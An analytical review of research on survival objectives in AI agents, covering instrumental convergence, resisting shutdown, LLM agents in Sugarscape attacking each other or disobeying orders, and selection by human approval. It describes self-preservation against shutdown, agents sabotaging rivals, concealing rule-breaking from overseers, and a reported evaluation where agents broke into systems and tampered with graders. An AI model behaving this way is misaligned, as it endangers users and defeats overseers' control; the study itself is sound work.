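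*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes an argument that draws a lesson for AI from human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have understood genetic fitness. Humans eventually could, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. By analogy, an AI system might behave well in training and then pursue something else once it became capable enough to have the choice.

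One reply is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never the target of selection. Suppose a breeder prefers pale moths. Her population begins with 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 of a variant for dark wings. After one round of breeding, the moths have passed on 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark one, so the variants' fitnesses, measured as copies passed on per original copy, are 45 and 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness. If she had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness, so it would be odd to say she was trying to produce fitness.

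Selection doesn't reliably raise fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

According to this reply, selection gave people desires such as hunger, lust and a wish to care for their children, and most people still have them. Contraception is also less of a break with the past than it seems, because people limited their families long before condoms, including by infanticide. In one 2022 survey, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, which is a large minority but far too few to show that humans have abandoned reproduction.

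The reply weakens the claim that humans suddenly turned against a goal they were built for. It is less reassuring about AI, because traits that always occurred together in the ancestral environment were selected together, and a new environment can still separate them. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents in CoinRun only for getting the coin, and the agents still learned to run to the right. This result counts against the argument that AI designers have an advantage over evolution because they can train for one fixed goal from the start.

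A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that its good behaviour doesn't keep up with. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human abilities rose sharply for reasons specific to evolution, so the human case gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn from AI training.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* offers the most optimistic reading of the human case. It accepts that the worry is about a powerful process creating an inner agent with its own aims, but argues that this did not end badly in the human case. Humans are an enormous success by any reasonable genetic measure, with a population of more than eight billion. On this view, it doesn't matter that individuals rarely think about their genes, because evolution tries out many imperfect individuals at once and only the result for the species counts.

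Steven Byrnes and others debated the optimistic view at length. One objection is that the same history fits many different criteria. Evolution so far looks equally consistent with favouring copies of DNA molecules and with favouring copies of genetic information in any form. If people one day replaced their DNA with something else or moved their minds into computers, that would be a disaster by the first criterion but might be a triumph by the second. Another objection, based on Goodhart's law, is that wants which only correlate with a criterion can serve it well until the agent becomes powerful enough to remake its world. Defenders of the optimistic view reply that none of this has happened yet, and that predicting a failure is not evidence of it.

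The size of the human population is weak evidence about what people want. In the patch world, a founder in the rich patch had on average 6.7 living descendants after 500 steps, and it would have had just as many whether it wanted descendants, food or a red light. Sperm donation is a better test, because it separates having genetic children from sex and from raising a family. If men mainly wanted to spread their genes, they would pay large sums to donate, but clinics often have to pay them.

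## Whether a survival objective makes agents dangerous

An agent that tries to stay alive becomes a problem when people want to switch it off, or when it can keep going only at someone else's expense. A patch-world creature that wants only food has a reason to avoid death, so such an agent could arise even without rewarding survival. Survival is an instrumental goal for that creature, a means to more meals. It would be a terminal goal for a creature that wanted to live whether or not living brought it anything else.

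### Survival as a means to other goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a rational agent a reason to protect itself, since it can usually do more for the goal if it survives. The general idea is called instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Turner and colleagues proved a version of it for reinforcement learning in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

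A small example shows the core of the proof. Suppose a creature can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one final state, or refuse and choose one of three other states to stay in permanently. Each of the four states gets a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. The shutdown state will have the highest reward one time in four, so refusal is the best policy for a patient creature under three quarters of these reward functions. If refusing gave it 99 states to choose from instead of three, refusal would be best under 99 in 100.

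The theorem is about the best possible policies when no state is favoured in advance, but designers don't choose rewards at random, and training may not find the best policy. To resist shutdown, an agent would also have to predict that it will lose something by being shut down, have some way to prevent it, and care enough about the time afterwards to act. The Minecraft agents that gathered materials but never learned to eat may have failed at the first of these steps.

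How much an agent would give up to keep an operator away from the switch also depends on its patience. In the safe patch, a food-maximising creature with a discount factor of 0.99 has a future worth 10 meals and would give up nine meals to protect it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same creature would give up fewer than two.

### What a terminal goal adds

Rewarding survival increases the number of meals a creature must be offered before it will accept shutdown. At a discount factor of 0.99, the food-maximiser would do better to take 11 meals immediately and be switched off than to keep living. If it also earned 1 for every living step, its future would be worth 110 meals, and it would need to be offered more than that. A creature that wanted only survival would not accept shutdown for any number of meals.

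The two kinds of goal also lead to different behaviour when the food runs out for good. A food-maximiser then has no reason to avoid the off switch, but an agent that values survival for its own sake still does. Designers can therefore make an agent with an instrumental survival goal safer by giving it a task that ends. This doesn't work when survival is the terminal goal, because the agent still wants to survive after finishing the task.

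Training an agent on survival doesn't guarantee that it will want to survive for its own sake. Yoshida's creature never encountered an off switch. It might have learned to want a healthy battery, in which case it would have no reason to resist a switch that left the battery alone. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on text about shutdown, so it can recognise shutdown as the end of its activity without having experienced it.

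### Ethics in a text adventure

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) tested whether agents that try to survive behave less ethically as their world becomes more dangerous. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote short adventure scenes, each with four possible actions. It also decided which actions would kill the agent and scored how ethical each action was, using a chart that gave love 100 points, altruism 98, a neutral attitude 50, greed 5, and selfishness and cruelty 0.

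Three kinds of agent played the game. Two were neural networks, one trained with an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT and the other with a statistical method called stochastic variational inference. The third was GPT-4o itself. Each agent estimated its chance of surviving each action and used those estimates to choose. The game ran for 500 scenes at each of three danger levels (2, 5 and 8 out of 10), with a round of training after each block. It then ran for 300 test scenes that mixed the levels.

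In the test scenes, GPT-4o's average ethical score fell as danger rose, with a correlation of −0.88. The correlation was −0.74 for the statistically trained network and −0.94 for the evolved network, though the last figure is based on so little data that chance could easily explain it. Waldner and Miikkulainen concluded that selecting for survival increases the risk of unethical behaviour. In a revised version of the paper, however, GPT-4o's choices became slightly more ethical as danger rose, and the other two agents showed no significant link.

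Even the original result would have been weak evidence, because the game itself set ethics against survival at high danger. The instructions told GPT-4o that ethical decisions should generally be harder to reconcile with immediate survival at higher danger levels. The scenes it wrote followed this pattern:

| Danger level | Average ethical score of choices that led to survival | Average ethical score of choices that led to death |
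|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

An agent that always picked the choices that kept it alive would look kind at level 2 and much less kind at level 8, even if it ignored ethics throughout. The scoring added to this effect because Waldner and Miikkulainen designed it to give self-preserving behaviour low scores.

The evolved networks provide a better test of whether skill at surviving makes an agent less ethical. Their fitness measured how accurately they estimated survival, and in all three rounds of evolution it had almost no correlation with how ethical their choices were.

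### Language models in a world without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world in which agents gather food on a grid. They gave the models no survival goal but told them that moving and staying both use energy, that an agent without energy dies, and that agents can share energy with others nearby or kill them to take theirs.

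In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent that killed the other immediately could live for about 40 steps instead of 20. Masumori and Ikegami then repeated the test and told each agent, in one extra sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game.

In a separate experiment, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version, but in the other they had to cross a poison zone and were warned that stepping on it would soon kill them. The table gives the percentages of trials in which agents attacked and in which they followed the order to go north.

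| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went north, safe route | Went north, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
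| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o's rate was that high. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. The samples were also tiny. The averages and spreads reported for sharing fit six trials per condition, which would make GPT-4o's 83.3% five attacks in six trials. On that count, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when the game sentence was added, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

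The poison experiment is also hard to interpret, because the poison probably killed the agents before they could reach the treasure. The three models that always obeyed got an average of only 6.7 squares north, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had little reason to enter the poison. The models that refused may have wanted to live, or they may have worked out that the order was futile. A fairer test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards.

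Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of human writing. This is plausible, because people often write about staying alive. But they did not compare models trained on different text, and the large differences between models suggest that later training also mattered. Either way, the models had these tendencies before the experiment, so it doesn't show what training on a survival objective would do. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not describe current systems.

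### Agents that stop when their resources run out

Instrumental survival can distort an agent's decisions even if it never fights anyone. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. If bₜ is the budget after step t and rₜ is the reward at that step, then

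bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + max(−bₜ₋₁, rₜ).

The model is a version of the "survival bandit", named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing between uncertain rewards. The agent maximises its total reward and has to stop if its budget reaches zero. It gets no reward for surviving.

The stopping rule affects the agent's attitude to risk when its budget is small. The agent becomes cautious if it has many steps ahead of it, because stopping would forfeit all its later rewards, and reckless if it has few steps left, because it can't lose more than it has. With a large enough budget, it goes back to choosing whatever has the best average reward.

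Their worked example is an assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. When satisfaction runs out, the user leaves. A satisfied user is worth 10 points, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. Suppose there is one round left and the budget is 10:

| Reply | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the assistant | Chance that the user stays |
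|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant gives the extreme one because a loss of 100 can take only the 10 points it has left. The user, its principal (the person it acts for), bears the whole loss. With one round left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

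An assistant that valued only its own survival would make a third choice, asking for more detail in every round and never answering, like the simulated walkers that collected their survival bonus by standing still. In this example, a terminal survival goal makes the agent useless, while an instrumental one makes it dangerous to the user.

A larger penalty for the worst result doesn't help, because the assistant would still lose only 10 if the designer changed −100 to −1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that a designer can rule out a bad result by rewarding an alternative if some other action leads to entirely different results, as asking for more detail does here. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user would make the assistant ask for detail, which would rule out the disaster, but the user would get something worth 1 instead of 7. To get the moderate answer by changing only one reward,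 the designer would have to reward the assistant for leaving the user dissatisfied.

The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. In the calculations, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when it planned somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. With 200 rounds left, the conversation is worth roughly 1,400 points to the assistant, so a 5% chance of ending it lowers the expected score by about 70 points. The assistant then does better by asking safe questions for a while to build up the budget. The smaller the difference in survival chances between the safe and the risky action, the further ahead the agent has to plan.

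A longer horizon makes the assistant less reckless with its user, but it also gives the assistant more to lose if an operator stops it, and therefore a stronger reason to resist shutdown. The calculations assume a single resource and a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities, so they identify incentives but don't measure how real assistants behave.

### What survival depends on

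One reply to these worries is that a survival objective pushes an agent towards whatever keeps it alive, which could be helping people. Masumori and Ikegami hope for what they call ecological alignment, in which agents that fit in with society's values get resources and support, and so last longer. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's agents kept their partners alive once the partners' needs counted as their own. But Dodgson and colleagues' filter chose which language models to keep based on whether they gained storage space, regardless of the effect on anyone else.

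A survival rule that seems to reward helpfulness can also reward sabotage. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents gather resources for shared projects on a small grid. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so only two remain after 40 turns. Suppose the agent in last place is 5 units behind the next one. It can save itself by contributing 6 more units or by reducing its rival's contribution by 6. Both work because survival depends on rank, but only the first helps the shared projects. An absolute target, such as 50 units per agent, would remove this reason to harm others.

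### Selection by human approval

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when survival depends on human approval. The model follows a lineage, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and each chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending a confidential document and withholding it. People then reward one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies, and the others produce none. The copies need not want to survive, because survival is only the selection criterion.

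Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. If a share f of the copies carries out the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf in the first kind of generation and m(1 − f) in the second. Its long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.8. The lineage does best when its copies choose each action as often as people reward it. This is the same logic as the Kelly reward described earlier, which favours families that avoid being wiped out. With m = 2, the results are:

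| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Typical growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 79% | 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct the first time people reward the rule |

A single copy has the best chance of surviving if it always does the task, but a lineage of such copies dies out. If people never reward the task in some situation, it is best never to do it there, so selection can produce a strict rule as well as a compromise.

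A sandbox is a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is complete, so the best lineage there always does the task. Brennan and colleagues simulated a human environment with 144 situations, in which people rewarded the rule in 61% of generations. A lineage from the sandbox would last an average of 1.6 generations there. High sandbox scores therefore don't predict how an agent will behave when conduct matters.

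Giving the agent a fixed weight for each objective doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough task reward can outweigh the rule. In the simulation, Brennan and colleagues chose the best possible weights and looked at situations where people never reward the task. With conduct stakes at one fairly high level, the agent broke the rule about 0.5% of the time when the task was worth 1, 29% when it was worth 3 and 78% when it was worth 4.

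An agent that learns from what people reward does better. It counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation and divides its copies among the actions in proportion. If it starts with one imaginary observation of each kind and people then reward following the rule 100 times in a row, about 1% of its copies still break the rule. Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. A larger task reward doesn't undermine it, because the agent ignores how much the task is worth.

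Later training in a sandbox can undo socialization. After 100 lessons from people, it takes 100 sandbox lessons before half the copies break the rule. If an evaluator checks one copy after each sandbox lesson, a first violation becomes more likely than not after 12 lessons. If the evaluator checks 100 copies, there is a 63% chance of finding at least one violation after the first lesson. A learner that forgets earlier lessons loses almost all of the protection they gave. If it moves its behaviour a tenth of the way towards each new lesson, like the learner in the first section, seven sandbox lessons are enough to reverse its disposition, however long people trained it.

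A designer could prohibit the action outright, which prevents violations in any environment. But if the designer is wrong and people sometimes reward the action, the whole lineage dies out when that happens. A very strong initial belief in the rule is a compromise between learning and prohibition, but it protects a large deployment poorly. If the agent starts out 99% sure that people never reward the action, and they never do, a single copy has about a 99% chance of never breaking the rule over a very long run. With 100 copies, the chance that none of them ever breaks it is about 37%.

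### Where approval could go wrong

This model depends mainly on three assumptions. The least serious is that a lineage has so many copies that the share taking each action exactly matches that action's probability. If a lineage had ten copies and each had an 80% chance of choosing the task, all ten would choose it about 11% of the time, and the lineage would die out if people then rewarded the rule. Assigning two copies to the rule in advance would avoid this.

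The assumption that people judge all copies alike matters much more. If each customer independently judged only their own copy, the lineage would do best by always completing the task, even though people reward following the rule 20% of the time. Some copies would fail in every generation, but the others would replace them. Brennan and colleagues calculated that when the judgement is common to all copies only half the time, the lineage does best by completing the task 88% of the time, up from 80%. Shared verdicts, such as a regulator's decision about a whole model, therefore provide much more protection than ordinary customer choice.

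Brennan and colleagues also assume that an agent's actions can't influence what people reward. Suppose a lineage always completes the task but, whenever people wanted it to obey the rule, hides what it did so well that they believe it obeyed. With m = 2, this lineage doubles every generation and grows 1,024-fold in ten, while the lineage that matches human rewards typically grows about sevenfold. Selection by approval would then favour concealment, and a fitness-seeking agent that understood the process would have a reason to attempt it.

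Agents have already tried to influence the process that scores them. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired the behaviour.
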